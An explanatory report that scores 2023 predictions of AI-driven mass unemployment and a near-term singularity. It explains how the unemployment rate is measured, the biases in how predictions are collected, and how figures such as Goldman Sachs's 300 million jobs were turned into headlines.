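# Predictions made in 2023 of mass unemployment and a near-term AI singularity: what was said, what happened, and how to score it

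## What people were arguing about in 2023, and what a checkable prediction needs

In 2023, commentators, banks, AI companies and online communities made many public predictions about artificial intelligence. Two common subjects were mass unemployment, meaning joblessness far above that of an ordinary recession, and the arrival within a few years of machines that match or outdo people at thinking, which some called the singularity. As of December 2026, a reader can check some of these predictions against the record. Others have deadlines that have not passed, and a fair number were worded so loosely that it is hard to say what would make them true.

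The predictions followed the release of two products by OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco. The first was ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers whatever a user types, released on 30 November 2022. It ran on a large language model, which *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com editors, 2025) describes as a program that learns from vast amounts of text to read, write and converse. OpenAI had built such models for years, including GPT-3 in 2020, but none had reached nearly as many people. The bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023, two months after its launch. Reuters reported that this made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*). The estimate came from an outside analyst, so the exact number is uncertain, though there is little doubt about the scale.

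OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023 and published exam results with it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, where the earlier GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. People understandably started extrapolating, because the bar exam controls entry to a well-paid profession and the score had risen that far in one model generation. The report's reasons for caution got less attention. OpenAI described GPT-4 as less capable than people in many real-world situations, warned that it made up facts, and reported that it solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site Leetcode. A reanalysis by Martinez, summarised in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), also lowered the bar exam result, to the 68th percentile of people sitting the July exam.

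By the end of March 2023, worries about jobs and superhuman machines had merged. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter of 22 March that more than 31,000 people eventually signed, called for a six-month halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4. It asked whether humanity should "automate away all the jobs", and in the next sentence whether it should develop minds that might replace us. The World Economic Forum (2023) included the letter in its monthly AI round-up beside a headline that generative AI could automate 300 million jobs. That figure measures exposure, meaning work that AI could in principle do, rather than expected layoffs.

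A person can be right about one of these claims and wrong about the other. A system that only did bookkeeping could put bookkeepers out of work without being generally intelligent. A machine that matched people at everything might replace few of them because it cost too much to run.

### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. Speakers in 2023 set different thresholds for "roughly all", often without stating them, and *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for people who write forecasting questions, lists "AGI" as an example of a term with many meanings. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A singularity is a point at which machines smarter than people drive change too fast for people to foresee or steer. Testing a machine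 could in principle show whether it is AGI or superintelligent, but not whether a singularity is happening, because that depends on the pace of events in the world outside the machine.

The reasoning behind the singularity goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one than people could. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His prediction had a deadline and a probability above one half, and the century ended without such a machine.

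Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, popularised the word "singularity" in its present sense. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993, began: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Vinge added that the human era would end shortly after that. The thirty years ended in March 2023, the same month that GPT-4 and the pause letter were released.

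Vinge's essay gives a date range for superhuman intelligence that still has four years left: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave calendar dates because AI enthusiasts had already been making such promises for thirty years, and he didn't want to be accused of predicting something that would always be "thirty years from now". *Vernor Vinge*, an entry in the anonymous online archive Boys Who Cried AI, omits this range and marks his prediction as closed and incorrect because superhuman intelligence hadn't arrived by 2023.

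Vinge also described the event differently in the two passages. In the abstract he predicted the *means to create* superhuman intelligence, which might exist some time before anyone uses them, while in the body he predicted its creation. AI was only one of his four routes. The others were computer networks that "wake up", people so closely joined to computers that they count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. On the plainest reading, the thirty-year claim about creation was wrong, as OpenAI's own account of its best model that month shows. The claim about 2030 is still open, and a fair record has to include both.

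Unlike most forecasters, Vinge described how the world would look if he were wrong. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines that nobody could develop any further. He also named signs that the singularity was approaching. One was automation moving into higher and higher levels of work, until the old predictions of "true technological unemployment" came true.

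### What the unemployment rate counts

Governments publish an unemployment figure every month, which makes unemployment seem much easier to check than a singularity, but the figure measures something narrower than being without a job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, the American figure comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Interviewers ask people what they did in a particular week, never whether they are unemployed, and the answers determine whether they are counted as unemployed.

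Anyone who did any paid work that week, including part-time or temporary work, counts as employed. To count as unemployed, a person must have no job, be available to start one, and have actively looked for one in the previous four weeks. Applying for a job or contacting an employer counts as actively looking, but just reading job advertisements doesn't. People waiting for an employer to recall them from a temporary layoff count as unemployed even if they haven't looked for work. The employed and the unemployed together make up the labour force. Everyone else is outside it, including students, retired people, and people who want work but have given up applying.

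- Unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ labour force
- Labour-force participation rate = labour force ÷ civilian population aged 16 and over, leaving out people in institutions

People who stop looking for work therefore drop out of both the top and the bottom of the first fraction. A hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, where 50 lose their jobs to a machine, shows how much this can matter.

| | Working | Looking | Neither | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
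|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 25 | 375 | 4.0% | 62.5% |
| All 50 look for new work | 550 | 75 | 375 | 12.0% | 62.5% |
| All 50 give up looking | 550 | 25 | 425 | 4.3% | 57.5% |

The town loses the same number of jobs in both cases, but the headline unemployment rate triples in one and barely moves in the other. The employment-population ratio, the share of adults who have work, falls from 60% to 55% in both. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes broader measures of unemployment. The broadest adds people who want a job and have searched within the past year but not the past month, and people who work part-time for economic reasons.

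Something like the bottom row happened on a small scale in November 2026. American employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to a labour force that shrank by about 178,000. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) gives the participation rate as 61.8%, down a tenth of a point. None of this shows that AI pushed anyone out of work. The economist Dean Baker, whom Xinhua quoted, pointed to near-zero net immigration, and one of the analysts in Rainey's article took the same report as a sign of full employment. So a forecaster who predicted mass joblessness should not lose on the unemployment rate alone, and a fall in participation is not enough for the forecaster to win.

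### Event, deadline, probability, source

Philip Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has spent years running forecasting tournaments. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) described high-status commentators who present a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, time frame and likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. He granted that this is sensible for someone with a reputation to protect in a world full of surprises. Tournaments require people to give explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes within set periods. Metaculus is a website where thousands of people make forecasts and receive scores, and its *Question writing and submission guidelines* also require an authoritative source that will still be available when the outcome is checked.

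A checkable prediction has an event, a deadline, a probability and a source that settles it. This one has all four: there is a 91% chance that the US unemployment rate for December 2023, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics first reports it, will be at least 3.5% and below 4.0%. The rate was in that range. I put the prediction together from the terms and final crowd forecast of *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for December 2023?*, a question on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site. The sentence "Advanced AI could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth", which the Future of Life Institute took from an earlier set of principles for the field, has none of the four. Vinge's remark about 2030 has some but not all of them.

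| Part | Good Judgment Open | Vinge | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | US unemployment rate from 3.5% to just under 4.0% | Creation of greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes | "A profound change", undefined |
| Deadline | December 2023 | 2030, and not before 2005 | None |
| Probability | 91% | High, but no number ("I'll be surprised" otherwise) | None; "could" fits any outcome |
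| Source | Bureau of Labor Statistics, first release | None | None |

The unemployment forecast was admirable in form but showed little foresight. The 91% was the crowd's final forecast when the question closed. By then the figures up to November were public, and the unemployment rate seldom moves far in a month. The institute was appealing for action, and a warning without a date can still be worth heeding, but it cannot be scored.

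Many people in 2023 were willing to make predictions that could be scored. That January, about 3,300 readers of one blog gave probabilities on fifty questions about the months ahead, and Scott Alexander (2024) published the scores in *Who Predicted 2023?*. But those questions, such as whether Joe Biden would lead the Democratic primary field, had answers that were fairly easy to determine. The big questions about AI are harder to score. Metaculus recommends the Clairvoyance Test, which a question passes if someone who truly saw the future could say definitely whether the event happened. One of its examples of a question that is hard to get past this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. The suggested remedy is to ask several narrower questions instead. That works, but the narrower questions may miss what the speaker cared about.

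Predictions about jobs are also hard to check because the predicted event usually includes a cause. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a market titled *Will AI cause the US Unemployment Rate to exceed 10% before 2030?* It has a threshold, a deadline, a market price that serves as a probability, and a link to the official data series. Users still asked what "cause" meant. In December 2023 the market's creator conceded that it was "a judgement call" and offered a rule that AI must be directly responsible for at least three percentage points of the rate, according to sober economic analysis after a wait of at least six months. Under that rule, the market could resolve No even if unemployment reached 12%. A Metaculus question from September 2023, *Will the US unemployment rate reach 10% before 2031?* (txmerritt, 2023), left the cause out of its title. That form is far easier to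 settle, but the question could resolve Yes because of another pandemic rather than AI.

### Five possible verdicts

This report rates each claim as of 6 December 2026 as true, false, partly true, not yet due or too vague to settle. A claim is partly true if it combines several events and only some of them happened. txmerritt's question and Vinge's 2030 range are not yet due. The line about a profound change in the history of life is too vague to settle unless someone writes out strict, plain and lenient readings of it and tests each one.

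Vague wording is a different problem from doubt about the facts. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and as "Annulled" when events overturn an assumption behind it. Neither outcome counts towards anyone's score.

Leaving out predictions marked "not yet due" can bias the score. A prediction that something will happen by 2030 can be confirmed as soon as it happens, but it cannot be proved false until the deadline. The reverse is true of a sceptic's prediction that it will not happen by 2030. Counting only the predictions settled by 2026 therefore favours people who predicted upheaval, because the count includes their early successes and the sceptics' early failures but omits results that can be known only at the deadline.

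## Collecting the predictions without picking only the loudest

The choice of which predictions to score can determine the result. Suppose that in 2023, 100 people say whether they expect AGI by the end of 2026, and 20 of them do. A collector who reads the news and social media notices bold claims more easily than dull ones, so the list includes 16 of the 20 people who expect AGI but only 4 of the 80 who don't. If AGI fails to arrive, 80% of the people were right, but only 20% of those on the list were. If it does arrive, the percentages swap. The collector could grade every entry honestly and still misjudge how well people forecast.

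### Jessica Taylor's list

Jessica Taylor, who writes on the forum LessWrong, collected AI predictions during 2023 by setting an email reminder for the date by which each should have come true. *2023 in AI predictions* lists most of those reminders in date order, and Taylor invites readers to add more. She saved the claims before knowing how they would turn out, whereas somebody who searches backwards from 2026 will mostly find the predictions that people still talk about. But her collection was limited to predictions she happened to see and thought worth a reminder.

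Most speakers gave a period rather than a date. Taylor generally gave them the benefit of the doubt by using the end of the period, so a remark about "3-5 years" was listed under October 2028. Some remarks needed more guesswork. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, asked when the last person who would ever be employable at intellectual labour had been born: "2016? 2020?" Taylor listed this under December 2034, which is 2016 plus 18 years or 2020 plus 14, and added a note about the uncertainty. Adding 14 years to 2016 would give 2030, and adding 18 to 2020 would give 2038.

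A reader commented that the list seemed to focus on people who expected AGI soon, and asked why Taylor hadn't recorded the many others who had said that it wasn't close, or that the chance within three years was below 30%. Taylor replied that long timelines seemed like the default, so they didn't stand out, and that many people in her own circles were making specific, falsifiable claims about short ones. She was willing to add the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, but in a quick search she hadn't found a date before which either had ruled out AGI.

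The reader pressed the point, asking why it did not count as falsifiable when some distinguished experts put the chance of AGI by 2027 below 1%, since they would be badly wrong if it came that year. The reader was right about the logic. The forecast has an event, a deadline and a probability, and it can be tested in the same way as a confident prediction that AGI will come by 2027.

Some doubters did make specific claims. In March 2023, dfoxfranke (2023) made fairly sceptical forecasts for March 2028 in *5-year predictions about the future of artificial intelligence*, with confidence levels as percentages. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reviews his own dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight every year, and many of them give a date before which something won't happen. Taylor's difficulty in finding such claims was still real. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini complains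 that sceptics would rather say AI can never reason than name a game it will never win, because somebody could refute the claim about the game. He also complains that enthusiasts say AI will be as smart as a PhD but won't name the exam it will pass. Vagueness can explain why checkable claims were scarce, but not why nearly all the ones Taylor found came from one side.

Taylor added five entries after the complaint. One put the chance of AGI by 2043 at under 5%, and another put it at under 1%. The economist Robin Hanson expected AGI to take centuries, and a LessWrong writer called Tsvi gave a median of about 2075. The fifth, from Ng, doesn't really answer the objection, because it gives no date for AGI. It multiplies three small probabilities to get a one-in-ten-million chance that AI causes human extinction within 100 years.

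The finished list has 22 entries, and these five additions are the only ones dated 2043 or later. They make the list fairer but don't yet change its score, because the six predictions that had come due by the end of November 2026 were all among the original 17. Only one of those six, Taylor's own guess about a word puzzle, leaned towards AI falling short.

Taylor, writing as jessicata, later called her list in *2025 in AI predictions* a "convenience sample", meaning one made of whatever was easy to reach, and said she preferred near-term claims because she could evaluate them sooner. She also pointed out that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect AI to be impressive in the near term. Counting hits and misses from lists like these can therefore measure how the quoted people did, but not how well people in general foresaw AI.

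### Other places to look

Every alternative to saving striking quotes has its own way of letting claims in, and so its own bias.

| Source of predictions | How a claim gets in | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Notable quotes | A collector notices it | Bold claims crowd out dull ones |
| Everything said by a fixed list of people | The speaker is on the list | Famous and talkative people dominate |
| Survey panels | Someone answers a set question | People who decline to answer are missing |
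| Forecasting platforms | Someone turns it into a question | Vague hopes and fears never become questions |
| Annual community threads | A member posts it | Members tend to share interests and outlook |

A reader of Taylor's 2025 list suggested a program that would gather every casual prediction by the top 100 or so AI influencers and grade them automatically. This would catch the boring claims along with the exciting ones. But people can become influential by making exciting claims. It would help to choose the names before reading their predictions, and to choose them by something unrelated to forecasting, such as the office they held.

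Surveys are better at reaching people who would never have volunteered a prediction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews one in which experts dated a long list of AI milestones. They gave the years by which they thought each milestone had a 10% and a 90% chance of being reached, so even those who expected very little progress had to give dates. The median forecast for AI sorting previously unknown objects into classes was mid-2020, and Asterisk's grader dated the achievement to 2021. The grader calls it "hard and subjective" to say when AI first managed something, so scoring the forecasts takes judgement even when the sample is good.

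Survey respondents may also be answering different questions. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a community poll that reused two questions from a 2023 LessWrong survey, asked for the median year of AGI, of the singularity, and of things becoming "crazy". Respondents could define "crazy" however they liked. The suggested definitions described very different futures, including unemployment above 20% in most countries and economic growth above 10% a year.

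On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, people have to agree on the question first, so the platforms miss whatever nobody turned into a question. One commenter found Taylor's 2025 list more interesting than Manifold's for this reason. Crowd forecasts also change from day to day, so "Metaculus said 2026" means little without the date the forecast was checked.

Some online communities open a thread around the new year where members post predictions for the months ahead. Reddit's r/singularity has one, but the forum attracts people already interested in the singularity, so its predictions are not a representative sample. The *2023 predictions thread* on Tildes, a broader discussion site, drew 44 comments and included a request that members attach a confidence score to everything, to make the later review easier. One member predicted major advances from combining language models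 with themselves and with other technology, then added "Everything just accelerates", which is too vague to score.

*Register your predictions for 2023*, on a forum for the effective altruism movement, also encouraged participants to give probabilities. One participant gave a 60% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a new global health emergency in 2023, and admitted that another hour of research might move the figure to anywhere between 10% and 80%. News stories rarely include that kind of admission. These threads are good evidence of what ordinary members expected to happen within a year, because people post before the outcome and include unexciting claims. They contain less about AGI in 2030 or joblessness in 2035.

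It seems better to score each type of source separately than to pool them. On the website AIMultiple, Cem Dilmegani analyzes 10,000 predictions about AGI, combining 11 surveys with over 6,000 participants, the views of 18 AI researchers, and forecasts from Manifold, Kalshi and Metaculus. But a survey answer, a remark in an interview and a market price are different kinds of evidence, and a large total doesn't cancel out the bias in any of them. Notable quotes are a reasonable sample of what the public heard in 2023, though a poor sample of what informed people believed.

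### How Ray Kurzweil got both 86% and 7%

The programmer Dan Luu tried the fixed-list approach on futurists. Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so that someone else had chosen the names, and looked for predictions old enough to check. Luu couldn't score several of them, including Stephen Hawking, whose predictions were too far in the future, and Alvin Toffler, whose predictions were mostly too vague. Among those with enough checkable claims, Patrick Dixon did best, at 10%. Ray Kurzweil, who wrote *The Singularity Is Near*, got 7%, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%.

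In a 2017 interview with Fortune, Kurzweil said that of the 147 predictions about 2009 he wrote in the late 1990s, 86% were correct and 78% were correct to the year. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, whom Luu quotes, gave the breakdown as 115 correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. The 78% figure includes only the 115, while the 86% figure also includes the 12 near misses. Kurzweil graded the predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring*.

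Even the number of predictions is open to argument, because a grader can count one paragraph about the future as a single prediction or as several. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports another self-assessment of the same 1999 book, in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in total.

Outsiders gave much lower marks. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, volunteers graded his predictions for 2009 on a scale from true to false. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a second group, the figures were 30% and 57%.

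Luu did not regrade the 147 predictions to get 7%, but graded the Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that Diamandis had cited, using an archived copy from the time. Some of the gap between 86% and 7% may therefore come from the sample. Much of the rest comes from strictness. Luu grades predictions as written, so a claim with four parts, three of which came true, is false. A generous grader would call it essentially correct, and someone who scored each part separately would give it 75%.

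In Luu's grading, the software engineer Steve Yegge's nine predictions from 2004 earn 4.5 points, or 50%, as written, but 7 or 8 points if the grader gives credit for getting the direction right. That raises his score by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points. The volunteers' grades put Kurzweil below half, and they seem the most trustworthy of all the Kurzweil figures because more than one person did the grading and none of them was Kurzweil.

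Luu says futurists gain inflated reputations by predicting something vague and claiming credit for anything that resembles it, or by making a great many predictions and mentioning only the hits. Someone who gets 20 predictions right out of 500 has an accuracy of 4% but can still point to 20 impressive successes. Luu also took a quick look at well-known pessimists and thought they had done no better than the optimists.

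A cautious forecaster's record can also overstate their skill. When everyone on the Wikipedia list did badly, Luu added some predictors he remembered as more accurate for comparison, and warned that choosing them this way could bias the results. One was the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his bets. Caplan's method is largely to wait for someone to say something rash and bet against it. Luu thinks this is useful, but notes that it will never predict a big change until the change is already very likely. An AI sceptic who bet only against the wildest claims of 2023 could build a similar record without knowing much about AI.

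### Writing each claim down

A log entry needs the speaker's exact words, the date, and a link to the recording or transcript, because headlines and short clips lose context. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and readers of Taylor's list argued over whether he meant lines of code. One of them checked the transcript and found that Amodei had been talking about jobs, which suggested but didn't prove that he meant economically useful code.

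The entry should also quote the whole sentence. Taylor's quotation from Elon Musk begins with AI "smarter than the smartest human at anything", which a headline writer could easily turn into a prediction for "within three years". But Musk went on to say that AI might not quite be smarter than all humans, and he applied the three years to writing a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's or discovering new physics, which are bold but different claims. The archive entry without Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has the same kind of omission.

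Collectors can also easily drop the conditions attached to a prediction. One person on the 2023 list said that *if* leaps in AI were three to five years away, people should start preparing. Taylor filed this under December 2028, although the speaker hadn't said the leaps would come. In 2025 she gave a 2035 deadline to a claim by the research group Forethought about a century of progress in a decade. A reader pointed out that Forethought's decade would begin only once transformative AI existed, and Taylor replaced the entry.

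The log should also record whether speakers are giving their own forecast or repeating someone else's. Taylor included some second-hand remarks for completeness and warned that the speakers might not agree with them. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that the time left to "weak AGI" on Metaculus had dropped from 20 years to 3 in 18 months. Taylor listed this under November 2026. But the forecast was the Metaculus crowd's median, so the crowd gave about even odds that weak AGI would arrive after that date. Tegmark's own claim, that people should stop calling AGI a long-term possibility, has no deadline.

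The "3-5 years" that Taylor dated to October 2028 came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said, "Everyone has gone from 30-50 years, to 3-5 years." This is a claim about what people believed in 2023, so it can be tested without waiting until 2028. Taken literally, it was false, since Hanson's "Centuries" is on the same list. Russell presumably meant that many experts had shortened their timelines a lot, which could be checked against a survey from that year.

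When a speaker later changes the date, the new version should get its own entry and the old one should stay. Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by saying that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. As Luu recounts, Ehrlich later changed this to the 1970s and 1980s, and later still denied making any predictions. A copy of the original page is worth saving.

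## What was predicted about jobs, and in what words

Probably the best-known number in the 2023 debate about AI and jobs was 300 million, from economists at the bank Goldman Sachs. They were estimating exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. Such an estimate has no deadline and could be right even if no employer ever laid anyone off. Other people gave numbers with deadlines, usually for one company or one occupation. Others said only that jobs would disappear, without giving a number or a deadline.

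### How Goldman Sachs got to 300 million

On 26 March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, a research note for investors. They used O*NET, a database that describes the work of more than 900 American occupations by 39 kinds of activity. After reviewing the literature on the probable uses of generative AI, they judged that it could automate 13 of the 39, including processing information, scheduling and administrative work.

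O*NET also rates the difficulty of activities from 1 to 7, and the economists assumed that AI could do those rated 4 or lower. In data analysis, an example of level 4 is working out the interest cost of financing a new building. Analysing what medical care costs at every hospital in the US is level 6, so they assumed AI couldn't do it. They also ruled out occupations whose workers spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labour.

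Next they calculated how much of each occupation's workload AI could take over, giving more weight to important and complex tasks. If an office clerk's weighted workload were 30% answering routine email, 15% booking meetings and 55% calming angry customers in person, AI could do the email and the bookings, so the job would be 45% exposed.

The economists found that about two-thirds of US occupations had some exposure to AI, and that in most of those AI could take over between 25% and 50% of the workload. After weighting each occupation by the number of people in it, they concluded that AI could automate a quarter of current work tasks in the US. The share was 46% in office and administrative support and 44% in legal work, but only 6% in construction. The result for the euro area was similar. For the rest of the world, they adjusted for each country's mix of industries and assumed that AI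 would not affect farming in emerging economies. They estimated that AI could automate 18% of work worldwide, or "the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs".

Readers can easily overlook the words "the equivalent of". If AI could do a quarter of the work of each of four people, it could do the equivalent of one full-time job, but all four would still have three-quarters of their work to do.

To estimate how many jobs AI would replace, Hatzius and colleagues assumed that it would probably replace a job if at least 50% of the job's weighted tasks were exposed. It would complement the worker if 10% to 49% were exposed, and make little difference below 10%. Under this rule, AI would replace 7% of current US employment, complement 63% and have little effect on 30%. About 160 million Americans were employed at the time, so 7% is roughly 11 million people.

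The hypothetical clerk's exposure is 45%, below the 50% cut-off, so the clerk counts as keeping the job. If routine email made up 35% of the work instead of 30%, exposure would reach 50% and the clerk would count as replaced. Such a small difference would be unlikely to decide whether a real office kept a clerk, and the economists wrote that they were assuming the cut-off "for illustration".

The economists also did not expect those 11 million people to stay unemployed. In their baseline, most of these workers find new jobs that are only slightly less productive. The effects are spread over ten years, starting when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, so the forecast has no calendar date. The electric motor and the personal computer reached that point about 20 years after the breakthrough. The economists were less optimistic about the short run. Technology has displaced workers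 faster than it has created new roles since the 1980s, and they thought generative AI's early effect on labour demand could be negative too.

The economists' claims also depend on how capable generative AI becomes. Their sentence about disruption in the labour market starts with "If generative AI delivers on its promised capabilities". Their estimate of the exposed share of US work ranged from about 15% to 35%, depending on the capabilities they assumed. They were unsure enough to leave the findings out of the bank's baseline forecasts, which suggests that they considered the findings a scenario.

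### From "exposed" to "lost"

Silicon Republic's *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* (2023), published on 29 March, three days after the Goldman Sachs report, reported that up to 300 million full-time jobs "could be lost". It omitted "the equivalent of", which turned parts of many jobs into whole jobs. The word "lost" also leaves out the 50% rule and the assumption that most displaced workers find other work. Further down, the article quotes the economists' view that AI was more likely to complement most jobs than to replace them, so a reader who finished it could have seen that the headline was too strong.

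Other journalists were more careful. The Independent's *Generative AI could hit 300 million jobs, Goldman Sachs says* used the vaguer verb "hit", which was closer to the original, and explained that two-thirds of jobs "could be changed". A year later, Confino (2024), in *The Goldman economist who predicted the financial crash and soft landing*, placed the 300 million jobs in the US and Europe. Goldman's task data came from those regions, but the 300 million figure was an extrapolation to the whole world.

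The other often-quoted exposure estimate came out earlier the same month. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues (2023) counted a task as exposed if access to a language model could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. They estimated that around 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and around 19% could have at least half affected. If companies also built other software around the models, that second share could be as high as 49%.

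That upper figure is probably the one that Jeff Maggioncalda, then head of the online education company Coursera, often cited. Fortune (2024) repeated it and added that such a high rate could put jobs at risk. It might, but the exposure figure would be the same whether a lawyer who drafts contracts in half the time drafts twice as many, charges less and attracts more clients, or loses a colleague.

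### Numbers with deadlines

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023*, published on 30 April 2023, gave the expectations of 803 companies for 2023 to 2027. The companies employed more than 11.3 million people in total, and the forum applied their answers to a dataset of 673 million jobs. Employers expected 69 million jobs to be created and 83 million to be eliminated by 2027, a net loss of 14 million, or 2%.

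This prediction can be checked because it names an event and a deadline, but AI is only one of the causes. Employers expected the largest net job losses to come from slow economic growth, supply shortages with rising input costs, and the rising cost of living. When the forum asked about AI, 50% of organisations expected it to increase jobs and 25% expected it to cause losses. Employers had also lowered their expectations for automation in general. In 2020 they expected machines to do 47% of business tasks within five years. In 2023 they estimated that machines did 34% and expected 42% by 2027.

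Employers expected 26 million fewer record-keeping and administrative jobs by 2027, such as cashiers, bookkeepers and secretaries, and thought digitalisation and automation would be the main reason. This is the closest the report comes to a dated prediction of job losses from technology.

Headlines dropped most of these distinctions. Malinga (2023), in *Artificial intelligence revolution to displace 83m jobs by 2027*, attributed the entire gross loss to AI, including jobs that employers expected to lose to a weak economy. Horowitz's CNN article, *14 million jobs worldwide will vanish in the next 5 years*, used the net figure and mentioned the weakening economy in the first sentence. But a survey of employers' expectations can't support a claim as firm as "will vanish", and the 14 million was 2% of the jobs in the dataset.

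In May 2023, Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, said of the company's roles that don't deal with customers, such as human resources, "I could easily see 30% of that getting replaced by AI and automation" over five years. Roughly 26,000 people worked in those roles. Ford (2023), in *IBM's CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*, calculated that 30% would be roughly 7,800 jobs, about 3% of IBM's workforce of 260,000. Krishna expected AI to take over mundane tasks like writing employment verification letters, but thought it probably wouldn't replace some other parts of human resources, such as evaluating the make-up of the workforce, within the next decade.

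Ford also reported that IBM expected to pause hiring for roles AI could replace. IBM responded that there was "no blanket hiring 'pause' in place" (City A.M., *IBM could replace almost 8,000 jobs with AI*). In August Krishna said journalists had "slightly misquoted" him. He now described a five-year policy of not replacing people who left, at the normal rate of 5% to 6% a year (Confino, 2023, *IBM CEO who plans hiring pause for 7,800 jobs due to A.I*).

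Six per cent a year for five years is 30% of the original headcount, so the August version leads to nearly the same number as the May version without any dismissals. Anyone checking the prediction in 2028 will have to decide whether a job left unfilled counts as "replaced by AI", or whether IBM has to show that software is doing the work.

BT, the British telecoms company, announced its job cuts on 18 May. Webber (2023), in *BT to slash headcount by up to 55,000*, reported from the company's results statement that its workforce of 130,000, including contractors, would shrink to between 75,000 and 90,000, a cut of 40,000 to 55,000. The Independent's *BT to shed up to 55,000 jobs amid shift to AI* puts the remaining workforce at up to 95,000, which contradicts its own figure of at least 40,000 cuts. Reports usually gave the deadline as "by 2030", but according to Mobile World Live, BT planned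 to finish between its 2028 financial year, which ends in March 2028, and the end of its 2030 financial year.

It is less clear how many of these jobs AI was supposed to take. The BBC reported in *BT to cut 55,000 jobs* that up to a fifth of the cuts would come in customer services as technologies "including artificial intelligence" replaced staff. Mobile World Live cited British newspapers as saying that AI would replace 10,000 roles. The Independent reported that the same 10,000 jobs would go as BT "digitises" and customers use apps and websites instead of call centres, changes that needn't involve AI. BT also expected to need fewer contractors because its fibre network was nearly finished. It could therefore meet its full target even if AI contributed very little.

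### Statements about whole occupations, or all work

Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. On a call with UBS analysts in July 2023, he said that in India "outsourced coders up to level three programmers will be gone" within a year or two, while in France "you'll never fire a developer". Both remarks appear in Fox Business' *AI will replace outsourced coders in India in 2 years*. The software would be the same in both countries, so the difference must come from how easily employers can dismiss people, which is the explanation given in the OECD's *Stability AI CEO Predicts Mass Job Loss for Indian Outsourced Coders* (2023).

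Jessica Taylor's list uses the end of the period, which gives a deadline of July 2025. The predicted event is harder to define. Fox Business and the OECD wrote that "most" outsourced coders would lose their jobs, but Mostaque's quoted sentence covers everyone up to level three and nobody above it. "Gone" could also mean that the workers had moved on to something else.

He had made a bigger claim earlier, on the podcast Moonshots and Mindsets, that there would be "no programmers in five years". He said this before the UBS call, so the five years end by July 2028 at the latest. He later explained that he had meant traditional coders. By contrast, he said on the call that AI would work as a "co-pilot" rather than automatically, so classical programming would need fewer people, and he left open whether the rest would be needed for other things.

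Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained in a July 2023 Atlantic profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, that many people in AI pretend no one will ever be replaced. "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop," he said. He gave no number or date. Taken literally, his words describe something that happens in every economy every month, but he clearly meant more than that.

But in the rest of the conversation, Altman expected far better jobs to replace the old ones, and he told an audience of young people in Seoul that they were about to enter "the greatest golden age". He said he didn't know what the better jobs would be, but he thought people would always prefer a human for some of them, such as teaching. The journalist who profiled him found this hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for AI tutors. Altman had also said that the "marginal cost of intelligence" would fall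 very close to zero within ten years. That prediction has a deadline, but it is about prices rather than jobs. According to the profile, he also thought AI could move so much wealth from workers to the owners of capital that only massive redistribution would make up for it.

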